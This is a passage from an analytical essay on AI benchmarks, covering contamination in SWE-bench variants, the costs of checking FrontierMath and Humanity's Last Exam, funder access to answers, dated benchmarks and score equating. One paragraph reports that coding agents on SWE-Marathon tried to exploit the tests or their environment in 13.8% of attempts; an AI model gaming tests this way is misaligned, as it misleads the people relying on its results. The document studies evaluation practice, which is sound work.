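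SWE-rebench began with about 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 problems from 3,468 projects. Most were meant for training, and the team chose 294 for its first benchmark. It keeps adding recent issues, and it flags a model's result if the issues are older than the model. SWE-bench-Live began with 1,319 issues from 93 projects, and the team planned to update it every month. (Benchmarks in other subjects also use dated questions.)

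Neither team had people check every problem. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on the human reviews from Verified and used it to label new problems. Its labels matched the reviewers' 67% of the time on whether tests were fair and 79% of the time on whether issues were clear. The 79% figure does not show skill, because always giving the more common label would have been right about 80% of the time.

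### Old issues and fresh ones

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on Verified and on issues from March and April 2025, using the same harness. All seven did worse on the fresh issues. These are the top five:

| Model | Verified | Fresh issues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
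| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The Microsoft team found a similar gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 43.2% on Verified and 19.25% on SWE-bench-Live with the same harness and settings. Both teams suspected that preparation had inflated the old scores.

A difference in difficulty could explain gaps of this size without any contamination. GPT-4o's score roughly doubled when OpenAI's reviewers cut the original set down to Verified, even though both sets were equally old and public. Going back to unreviewed problems should therefore roughly halve a score. Half of Sonnet's 43.2% is 21.6%, close to the 19.25% it got on Live. The ratio may well differ for other models, but the gap is weak evidence that contamination is the main cause.

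The new problems also needed larger changes. The human-written fixes in SWE-bench-Live averaged 103 lines, three times as many as in the original SWE-bench. Sonnet solved 48% of the issues whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines.

Sonnet's success rate on SWE-bench-Live hardly varied with the date of the issue. If it had simply memorised whatever was on GitHub, it should have done better on the oldest issues, some of which had been public for about a year when the model came out. It could still have memorised SWE-bench's own problems, because people have copied and discussed those far more than ordinary issues, and memorisation increases with the number of copies. Sonnet also did slightly better on new issues from projects in the original SWE-bench than on issues from other projects (23.0% against 18.9%), but the first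 group had only 216 problems, so the difference could be chance.

The two DeepSeek models provide better evidence of preparation, since harder problems should lower both versions' scores. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points on Verified but did not beat it on the March and April issues. The evidence is still thin, because the March version led by 2.6 points on a set of issues from January.

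More recent results show how much the gap between old and fresh issues depends on which fresh issues a model gets. On 48 issues from January 2026, GLM-5 scored 42.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7%, according to the news site AI-Radar. On the next edition's 57 issues, the two models scored 62.8% and 65.3%, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. That edition also dropped a limit of 80 steps per problem, according to AI Productivity. GLM-5 scored 71.4% on Verified in Vals AI's test, so its gap shrank from 29 points to 9 in one edition. The contamination of Verified cannot have changed GLM-5's scores on fresh issues.

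The recited fixes show that contamination is real, but most of the gap probably comes from harder and less carefully checked problems. To separate these effects, reviewers would have to select new issues by the same rules used for Verified, much as GSM1k's new arithmetic problems were made to match the old ones.

### The cost of checking

Having people check each new set of problems would be expensive. SWE-bench Verified took 5,097 reviews to create. OpenAI's first audit took at least 828 more to examine 138 problems, and its second took 1,430. Programs did most of the filtering of the original pull requests, but people had to get the old versions of the projects running by hand. Jiang and colleagues conclude that continually updated benchmarks are hard to sustain, because repeated checking by people costs too much and automated checking can't guarantee quality.

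AI is reducing the work of checking problems. OpenAI's agents and engineers chose overlapping categories of fault for 74% of the problems that the agents labelled. But the agents found fewer broken problems overall than the engineers did, and missed more of the tests that checked too little.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for testing models, instead of adapting issues and tests that programmers wrote for each other. Newer benchmarks are also designed to catch what ordinary tests miss. Senior SWE-Bench, from Snorkel AI (2026), rates the quality of the code as well as whether it works. Opus 5 scored 62.1% in July on the simpler measure of whether its code works.

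*SWE-Marathon* (2026) goes further towards long projects and careful checking. Its makers looked for ways to cheat the tests before releasing them, a sensible precaution because agents tried to exploit the tests or their surroundings in 13.8% of attempts. The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, so a single task with an unfair test would lower the noise ceiling by five points.

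## FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam: the cost of writing harder questions

SWE-bench consists of problems that programmers had already written for one another. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam consist of questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the AI systems of the day. The ARC Prize Foundation's studio also makes its problems from scratch, but it can pay almost anyone to test a game, whereas only someone who knows algebraic geometry can check a question about it.

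### Prizes for stumping a model

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, each with a short, definite answer. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

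Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 passing questions. People with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the best.

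Humanity's Last Exam had a prize fund of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, or slightly less counting the private questions the organisers also kept. At most 550 questions won money, and contributors received only co-authorship of the paper for the other 1,950 or more. Keeping the top prizes and paying $500 for every other public question would have cost about $1.5 million, an average of $590 each.

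None of this includes the cost of reviewing. Each of the 13,000 questions got one to three reviews in the first round alone, for a total of 13,000 to 39,000, or 5 to 16 for every public question. (SWE-bench Verified needed about ten for every problem kept.) The organisers' paper doesn't report the reviewers' pay. If each review took half an hour and reviewers earned $50 an hour, the first round would have cost between $325,000 and $975,000, so reviewing may well have cost more than the prizes.

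Screening questions against current models also makes the first scores hard to interpret. When Humanity's Last Exam launched, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to the screening. Suppose models A and B each know a random half of the answers in a subject. If the organisers keep only the questions that A gets wrong, A will score 0% and B will still score about 50%, although they are equally able. Models released after the screening were in B's position, so the screening probably caused some of the early rise in scores.

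### Problems that take days to check

FrontierMath requires more work from each writer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed it with over 70 mathematicians, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, originally had 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. The model submits a small program that returns the answer, so grading is automatic.

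Checking the problems themselves is much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The error rate in Tier 4 was similar, with 12 of its 50 problems corrected and 7 removed.

Epoch's account doesn't include what it paid the writers, so the cost per problem can't be compared with the $200 for Humanity's Last Exam. The time needed for checking gives some idea of the scale. If one mathematician spent eight hours solving each of the original 350 problems independently, that would take 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. No single mathematician knows enough fields to solve them all.

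Humanity's Last Exam has also been repaired several times. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a "bug bounty" programme, open until March 2025, through which outsiders reported errors. The organisers also looked for questions that a model got wrong on its own but right with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Since then, the Center for AI Safety has maintained a corrected version called HLE-Rolling, with help from outside experts. Scale Labs intends researchers to switch to it once leading models reach the original's noise ceiling.

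A further refinement, HLE-Diamond, has only 1,000 questions. If only those are fit for use, the prize money comes to $500 per usable question, though the makers may have dropped some of the others for reasons besides errors.

### Fourteen months of Tier 4

On the day Epoch announced Tier 4, the best score was 6.25%, according to the prediction market Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is 3 of the 48 problems left after Epoch published two as samples. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that every earlier system had failed, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

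| Date | System | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.25% | 3 of 48 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Epoch normally stops a model after a million tokens, but *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system had no limit on how much text it produced or how often it called a model.

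Part of the jump between the last two rows came from corrections made to the problems in the June revision. In the worst case, all 19 faulty problems were among the 48, and a correct answer to any of them would have been marked wrong. Google's system would then have solved 23 of the 29 sound problems, or 79%. Some of the errors were probably harmless, so the true figure is between 48% and 79%.

Even so, the speed surprised forecasters. At one point, those in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that any system would reach 90% by the end of 2026.

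### A funder with the answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but this became widely known only after o3 had achieved a high score on it. Critics then learned that OpenAI also had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. According to *Thinking Machines*, Epoch and OpenAI responded that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back 50 problems for independent testing. Epoch now discloses on its page both the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

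OpenAI also ran its own tests, without Epoch's involvement, and got different scores from Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons: a more powerful harness, more computing during the test, or a different set of problems (180 in one case and 290 in the other).

A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still benefit from seeing them. It learns which topics they cover and how difficult they are, and can commission similar practice problems. It can also test several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that does best. Competitors without access can't do this, so even a modest advantage could rank the wrong company first. Outsiders also have no way to verify a verbal promise.

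A benchmark's private questions have to be hidden from everyone who builds the systems being tested, including any company that funds the benchmark. A company can fund a benchmark without seeing its questions. When Epoch tested Google's AI co-mathematician, Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and Google's developers could not watch the system at work.

Epoch withheld some problems from OpenAI, which makes it possible to check whether access to the others gave its models an unfair advantage. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see (25%) and three of the 28 that it could (11%). Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though eight solved problems are too few to prove much.

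Astra's result is stronger evidence. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and Astra missed only one problem in the tier. If OpenAI still has access to no more than 28 of the private problems, at least 13 are hidden from it, and Astra solved at least 12 of those.

### Ability or preparation?

Memorised answers therefore can't explain the rise on Tier 4. Extensive training on similar problems might explain some of it, since developers can use any amount of mathematics with answers that a program can check. We need evidence from outside the benchmark to tell whether such training produced real mathematical ability.

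*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress that OpenAI published in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a November 2026 report of a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

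Nobody could have trained a model on the answers to these problems, because nobody had them. Developers choose which successes to announce, so we can't infer from the proofs how often the systems fail, and a long research effort is different from a single benchmark run. But a system that was good only at FrontierMath-style questions would have made little progress on either problem. The scores and the proofs both indicate that mathematical ability rose a great deal.

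So Tier 4 saturated because models mastered it. Harder problems would separate the leading models again, but they would probably remove little distortion, since Epoch corrected its mistakes in June.

The case is less clear for Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions and answers have been public since early 2025. In mid-2025, every reported score was below 30%, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Scale Labs now lists a top score of 54.8% on the original 2,500 questions. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports scores of 68% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Those scores still differ enough to be informative.

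The proofs provide little evidence about Humanity's Last Exam, which includes questions on subjects such as hummingbird anatomy. The organisers kept some questions private so that scores on them could be compared with scores on the public ones. That comparison would be a direct check, but Scale Labs doesn't report results on the private set.

One indirect clue about memorisation comes from HLE-Diamond, where half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus 5.5 scores 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, and Astra scores 78% and 50%. A model that had memorised the published answers should do about equally well on both halves. The gap suggests that neither model has memorised most of the answers, but some contamination could easily go unnoticed in scores like these.

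### Problems without an answer key

Once models can solve every problem that experts can write and answer, testers can turn to questions that experts can't answer. Epoch now runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research questions. Specialist mathematicians and purpose-built programs judge the solutions, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru.

A program can sometimes check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. For instance, if a question asks for an object with certain properties, the program only has to test whether the proposed object has them. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but a program can easily check proposed factors by multiplying them.

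Such problems have no answer key that a funder could see in advance or that could contain errors, so they avoid two of the difficulties with FrontierMath. The organisers also don't need to pay someone to solve each problem before using it.

Unsolved problems are poor for comparing systems, though. Nobody knows how hard one is until somebody solves it. Every system may score zero for months, and those scores don't show which is closest to a solution. Each problem also works only once, because later models may have read the first solution in training. A fair comparison therefore requires giving the problem to every system before anyone publishes an answer. A steady supply of open problems can show that AI is doing new mathematics, but a buyer choosing between two models would learn little from it.

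### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Google took the opposite approach in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that change names, layout or similar details. A model attempts every question six times. Kelly and colleagues use these attempts to estimate how often it would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 out of 16.

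This measure is severe. If a model answers a question correctly in five of its six attempts, only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts exclude the wrong answer. Its score for the family is then 5/15, or 33%, even if it answers the other three questions correctly every time.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the family measure, where GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. The stricter scoring also widened the gaps between models. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on families. Changing the scoring can therefore make a benchmark that looks saturated informative again without changing the questions.

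Some of the spread is arithmetic. If a model were right 97.8% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has that single-try accuracy but does much better than 70% on families because its mistakes cluster on a few questions, which it nearly always gets wrong. The measure therefore depends on how a model's mistakes are distributed as well as how often it makes them. Across all the models, mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

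Easy questions took little time to answer but were not easy to write. Four people attempted each of the 315 original questions, taking a median of a minute and a half, so the human testing took roughly 30 hours in all. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people answered the original question correctly. It then dropped 115 of the remaining 251 (46%, close to FrontierMath's error rate) for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or unfaithful variations.

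The results don't show that models are less reliable than people. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that stayed in the test, which is below the leading models' single-try scores on the full set, and nobody asked them to answer the same question repeatedly. Google also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had gotten wrong. The test therefore shows that models have particular weaknesses, but it gives little evidence of how often they fail at everyday tasks.

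Google published 112 questions and kept 432 private. This keeps the private questions from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google also competes on the test, the same arrangement that caused trouble at FrontierMath. There is no sign that Google has exploited its access, and OpenAI's models hold the top two places.

Kelly and colleagues want tests of this kind to be "continually refreshed", because people will expect more of models as they improve. Google has started with a three-week contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Humanity's Last Exam used a similar method, with ten times the prize money.

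### The turnover of a composite index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, shows how quickly tests become outdated. Aigazine lists nine of the ten tests in version 3.0, which was current in late 2025, including Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level science test called GPQA Diamond and the 2025 edition of a school mathematics competition. None of the nine remains in its original form in version 5, which came out on 27 October 2026.

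In January, version 4 of the Intelligence Index replaced three saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. On 4 September, version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it. Version 4.3 replaced another test three days later.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 retired tests and nine in use. Five of the 14 are older editions of tests that remain in the index. One of these is Humanity's Last Exam, which HLE-Diamond replaced. *Nature* had published the paper on the original exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nine months earlier.

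Artificial Analysis has also moved towards hidden data. Tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 20% of the index before September, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it wants to make the results harder for companies to game. Most of these tests are probably semi-private in practice.

Version 5 of the index both drops saturated tests and hides questions, which solve different problems. Its physics test, CritPt, illustrates the first on its own. The full set has 70 research-level problems, but the index uses only the 40 left after removing those that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Removing them lowers scores and separates models better, but does not address whether models were prepared for the questions.

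The combination makes it hard to say why the results changed. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The gap is widest on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and a test of scientific computing, so harder questions seem at least as likely an explanation as open-weight developers having prepared for the public tests and then done worse on the private ones.

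Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than testers have for building meaningful new benchmarks. Frequent replacement also makes scores hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 led the index in August with 63, while the newer Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58. The newer model's score is lower because the tests are different, and Artificial Analysis has had to launch a separate index to track progress on one continuous scale.

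## LiveBench and LiveCodeBench: dated questions and comparison across editions

A question written in June can't be in the training data of a model whose training ended in March. Testers can therefore use publication dates as an easy alternative to keeping questions secret. They find out a model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer added no more data, and ask only questions that first appeared later. They usually grade the answers by program, because people would take too long to mark a new test for dozens of models every month. As models with later cutoffs come out, the testers replace old questions with newer ones.

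### Where the questions come from

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collects 511 problems that programming-contest websites published between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. The model reads each problem and writes a program that must pass a set of tests, about 17 on average. Thousands of contestants had already worked on the problems and would probably have noticed unclear wording, so the team avoided much of the checking that SWE-bench needed.

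Each problem keeps its contest date, so testers can pick a fair window for comparing any two models. If one model's training cutoff is in August and the other's is in November, they use only problems from December onwards. When a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, testers use the model's release date, which is safe because it always comes after the cutoff.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects, with 1,000 questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. For some tasks, a program turns new documents into questions. One task inserts common typing errors into the abstract of a recent scientific paper and asks the model to correct them. Another shuffles the sentences of a new film's plot summary and asks the model to put them back in order. The original text serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write or check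 answers. Other questions are reworded from recent mathematics competitions or produced by puzzle generators.

The LiveBench team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test would be new after about six months. It also planned to wait a month before publishing each month's new questions, so that a sixth of the test would be private at any time.

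*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new mathematics competitions within hours or days of each contest, which leaves developers almost no time to add the problems to a model's training data. The test is cheap to run because the contest organisers have already checked that the problems are original. In 2025, the team ran more than 50 models on 162 problems for about $2,000 in fees, compared with the $500,000 prize fund for Humanity's Last Exam. The drawback is that a single contest has at most 40 problems. Contests that require full proofs have only six, and two people have to grade each proof.

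### Scores before and after the cutoff

A model that has memorised contest problems should score lower on problems published after its training data ends. Jain and colleagues found such drops on LeetCode problems. The clearest was for a DeepSeek base model, which solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month the team gives for the model's release. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training data ended in late 2023. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, a drop small enough that chance or harder problems might explain it.

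The likely explanation for DeepSeek's result is that its training data included LeetCode problems, a possibility its developers acknowledged. Harder problems can't easily explain the result. GPT-4 Turbo can't have memorised any problem in the set, because its cutoff was April 2023, before the first one. Its score didn't change drastically from month to month. All the models were also fairly steady on AtCoder problems.

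White and colleagues cite similar evidence from Codeforces, another contest website. Models did much worse on problems published after their cutoffs, and they were more likely to solve an older problem the more often it appeared on GitHub.

However, exposure to old problems did not always produce a visible drop in scores on newer ones. The Claude 3 models had a cutoff of August 2023, so their training data could have included the first few months of LiveCodeBench, but their scores did not fall sharply on problems published after the cutoff. All these models are now out of date, but the same check would work on current ones if testers had enough new problems.

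### What became of the tests

As of July 2026, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench was still version 6, according to systems-analysis.ru. Its 1,055 problems stop at April 2025, so any model with a later training cutoff may have seen all of them.

The test also no longer separates the leading models clearly. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page lists it as archived because of saturation. In the last results, from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 90.52%, and the tenth model was less than three points behind. The ranking had also become odd, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 82.6%, four points below GPT-5 Mini, an older and smaller model.

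*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) is more favourable to continual refreshing. Versions of LiveCodeBench separated the top ten models for longer than HumanEval and MBPP, two fixed sets of short programming tasks, and Hudson credits the refreshing. LiveCodeBench's greater difficulty is at least as good an explanation. In 2024, DeepSeek's smallest chat model scored 59.8% on a stricter version of HumanEval but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Hudson also used published scores from many sources, so some of the spread between models may come from differences in how people ran the tests.

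LiveBench's makers still revise it. *Position* (2026) counts 21 tasks in seven categories, up from 18 in six. But the newest public questions date from November 2024, according to SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, so the team now seems to keep questions private for much longer than the month it planned.

Aigazine reports that LiveBench was revised in early 2026 to stop "benchmark maxxing", or tuning models to do well on public tests. After the revision, the top three models scored 76.20, 75.63 and 75.22, and the eighth scored 71.85. If LiveBench still had about 1,000 questions, chance would move each score by a little over a point. The scores would then probably be precise enough to distinguish the first model from the eighth, but not from the third.

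MathArena has a steady supply of new contests, but each year's contest is about as hard as the last. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests from 2025, and Balunovic and colleagues warned that contests with short answers might be saturated as early as 2026. AI systems have since helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so we can probably learn little from student contests about which of the leading models is best.

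### What a date doesn't guarantee

A new problem may closely resemble an old one. When Balunovic and colleagues searched the web, they found problems similar to 8 of the 30 in the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, and to 1 of the 30 in HMMT, a less prominent contest. Most were easy, and the team thought they had little effect on the scores.

Competitions also repeat their style every year, and developers can train on decades of past problems. Using newer questions does not prevent this domain-specific overfitting. LiveBench's typing-error task is an extreme case. Developers can create unlimited practice material for it by inserting errors into any text, even though the test itself uses new abstracts.

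The answer to a question can also become available before the question's official date. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, describe a monthly biology test built from newly published journal abstracts. They argue that such a test must change constantly because developers release models so often. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1. Writing questions by hand at that pace would be too expensive, so a language model writes each question and answer from an abstract, and a language model then checks them to filter out bad ones.

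Yang and colleagues date each paper by when it entered PubMed, a database of medical and biological research. But biologists often post a paper online months before a journal publishes it, so a model released in between could have learned the finding in training. Competition problems carry less of this risk because the organisers keep them secret until the day of the contest.

After publication, the problems quickly become training material. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A developer who removes the original may still train on a copy. Each question is therefore a clean test only for models that existed when it was published. GPT-5's 91.3% doesn't strictly meet this condition, because OpenAI released the model in August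 2025, months after the four contests. MathArena marks such results on its leaderboard.

### Is 60% worse than 70%?

Even when every question is uncontaminated, replacing questions makes it harder to compare models over time. If model A scored 70% on the spring edition of a test and model B scored 60% on the autumn edition, B may be weaker, or the autumn questions may be harder. LiveBench replaces its easiest tasks first, so its later editions are quite likely to be harder.

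The simplest fix is to run A on the autumn edition too, so that the two editions share a model. B is ten points better on the same questions if A scores 50%, and ten points worse if A scores 70% again. This comparison uses only the autumn scores, so answers that A memorised from the spring edition can't distort it.

After LiveBench's first two updates, models tested on every edition scored about 1.2% lower on average, which White and colleagues took as a sign that the test was getting harder. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.997 between successive editions. But this is weak evidence that new questions preserve a ranking, because more than 85% of the questions were the same each time.

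Companies withdraw old models, so eventually no model can be tested on both an early edition and a late one. Testers can then compare A with C indirectly, by comparing A with B on one edition and B with C on the next, but the errors add up with each comparison.

Shared questions are the other kind of link. Suppose that each edition has 100 questions and 20 of them appear in both. A got 14 of the 20 right in the spring, and B gets 16 right in the autumn. B did better on the questions they share, so its lower total would seem to come from harder questions among the other 80, of which it solved 44. (With only 20 shared questions, a difference of two could easily be chance, so a real test would need more.)

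But the shared questions are six months old when B answers them. If the testers have published them, B's developer may have trained on them, and the 16 right answers may reflect memorization. To prevent this, the testers would have to keep the shared questions secret, which dated questions were meant to make unnecessary.

### How examiners compare different papers

Tests for people have the same problem. Two students may take a university entrance test on different dates, with different questions, and the university still has to compare them. Examiners adjust the scores for differences in difficulty, a process called equating. To estimate those differences, they can include some of the same questions in both versions or randomly assign the two versions within a large group of students. If students given the first version average 62 and those given the second average 58, the second is probably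 about four points harder, because random assignment should make the two groups equally able.

Examiners can also match scores by rank. If 5% of contestants scored above 12 in one year and 5% scored above 10 in the next, a 12 in the first year counts as equal to a 10 in the second. Balunovic and colleagues used human results in this way to compare the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than predicted from their 2025 results and the human scores, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, which developers are less likely to include in training data.

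This method assumes that the contestants were equally able in both years, and that what makes an exam harder for people also makes it harder for models. Either assumption could be somewhat wrong. But such an error should affect most models similarly, so it can't easily explain why QwQ-Preview-32B stood out. Contamination is the better explanation, at least for that model.

Models that take both editions of a test provide a better link between them than students who do, because students get practice from the first edition, while a model can take both without learning anything if its developer doesn't update it in between. However, examiners can average over thousands of students, and AI testers often have only a few dozen models.

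### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends the use of shared models from editions of one test to dozens of different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each AI model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

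The invented example shows how the calculation works. Let both editions have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the spring edition at 0. A's score of 70% in the spring then means a capability of 0.85, because σ(0.85) is 70%. If A scores 50% in the autumn, the autumn edition's difficulty must also be 0.85. B's 60% puts it 0.4 above that difficulty, so its capability is 1.25. The formula can now estimate what B would have scored in the spring:

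| Model | Capability | Spring edition (difficulty 0) | Autumn edition (difficulty 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| B | 1.25 | 78% (estimated) | 60% |

The fair comparison on the spring edition is therefore 78% to 70% in B's favour. The more similar a benchmark's questions are in difficulty, the steeper the slope, and the more a small lead in capability changes the score. With a slope of 3, B would have scored 77% in the autumn, while A would still have scored 50%.

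The comparison depends on A having taken both editions. Without A's autumn score, we could add 1 to both B's capability and the autumn edition's difficulty, and the formula would still give B 60%. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

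The units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, at 0. The published index instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). On the original scale, the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single benchmark couldn't have shown this trend, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near the maximum on easy ones.

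The index can restore a long-run comparison, but it can't remove the effect of benchmark preparation from the scores. If a developer inflates its results on several benchmarks, the model's estimated capability goes up. *Frontier Lag* notes that the index also uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, which may favour models tested in more ways. Ho and colleagues add that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

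A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Even so, the models' overall ranking doesn't seem to depend much on which benchmarks are included. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks. The correlation is less reassuring about whether developers have raised their scores by preparing for the tests, because preparing for popular benchmarks in general could raise both measures.

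Benchmark makers can also plan the links in advance. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) first fits a similar formula to a few anchor benchmarks, chosen because they connect older models with newer ones and still distinguish the newer ones from each other. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) applies the method to individual computer-science tasks. It defines a task's difficulty as the capability at which an agent passes half the time. Half of its tasks have a difficulty roughly at or above the strongest agent's capability, so that agent still has plenty of room to improve.

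### Fixed tests for methods, new tests for new models

Jiang and colleagues, who surveyed work on fixing software issues, recommend fixed tests for comparing methods and refreshed tests for judging the latest models. A fixed test lets researchers repeat each other's experiments exactly, and contamination does less harm if every method uses the same underlying model.

Contamination can still make two methods harder to tell apart. If two harnesses use the same model, one might score ten points higher than the other on unfamiliar problems. But if the model has memorised the answers to half the test, both harnesses solve that half and the gap shrinks to five points. The better harness still wins, but the test needs more questions to show it. Comparing methods on a contaminated test is riskier when the methods are different ways of training a model, because one training set may contain more of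 the test than the other.

The second half of the advice seems right, but a benchmark stays fresh only if new problems keep being added. The LiveCodeBench problems stop at April 2025, so they are a fixed public test for a model trained in 2026. Developers should also compare scores on a refreshed benchmark only within one edition, unless shared models or questions link that edition to others.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose avoiding constant updates by publishing questions in an encoded form that a model could answer but couldn't usefully train on, so that one fixed test would stay uncontaminated for years. If this worked, it would protect the questions themselves, but developers could still train on similar ones, and the test would still saturate as models improved.

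## Dynabench, Chatbot Arena and Agent Island: problems supplied by opponents

Contests and new documents give testers fresh questions, but those questions don't get harder as models improve. An opponent trying to beat the model should supply harder ones as it improves. The opponent can be a person looking for mistakes, a rival model, or a program that invents tasks for a learner.

### Dynabench

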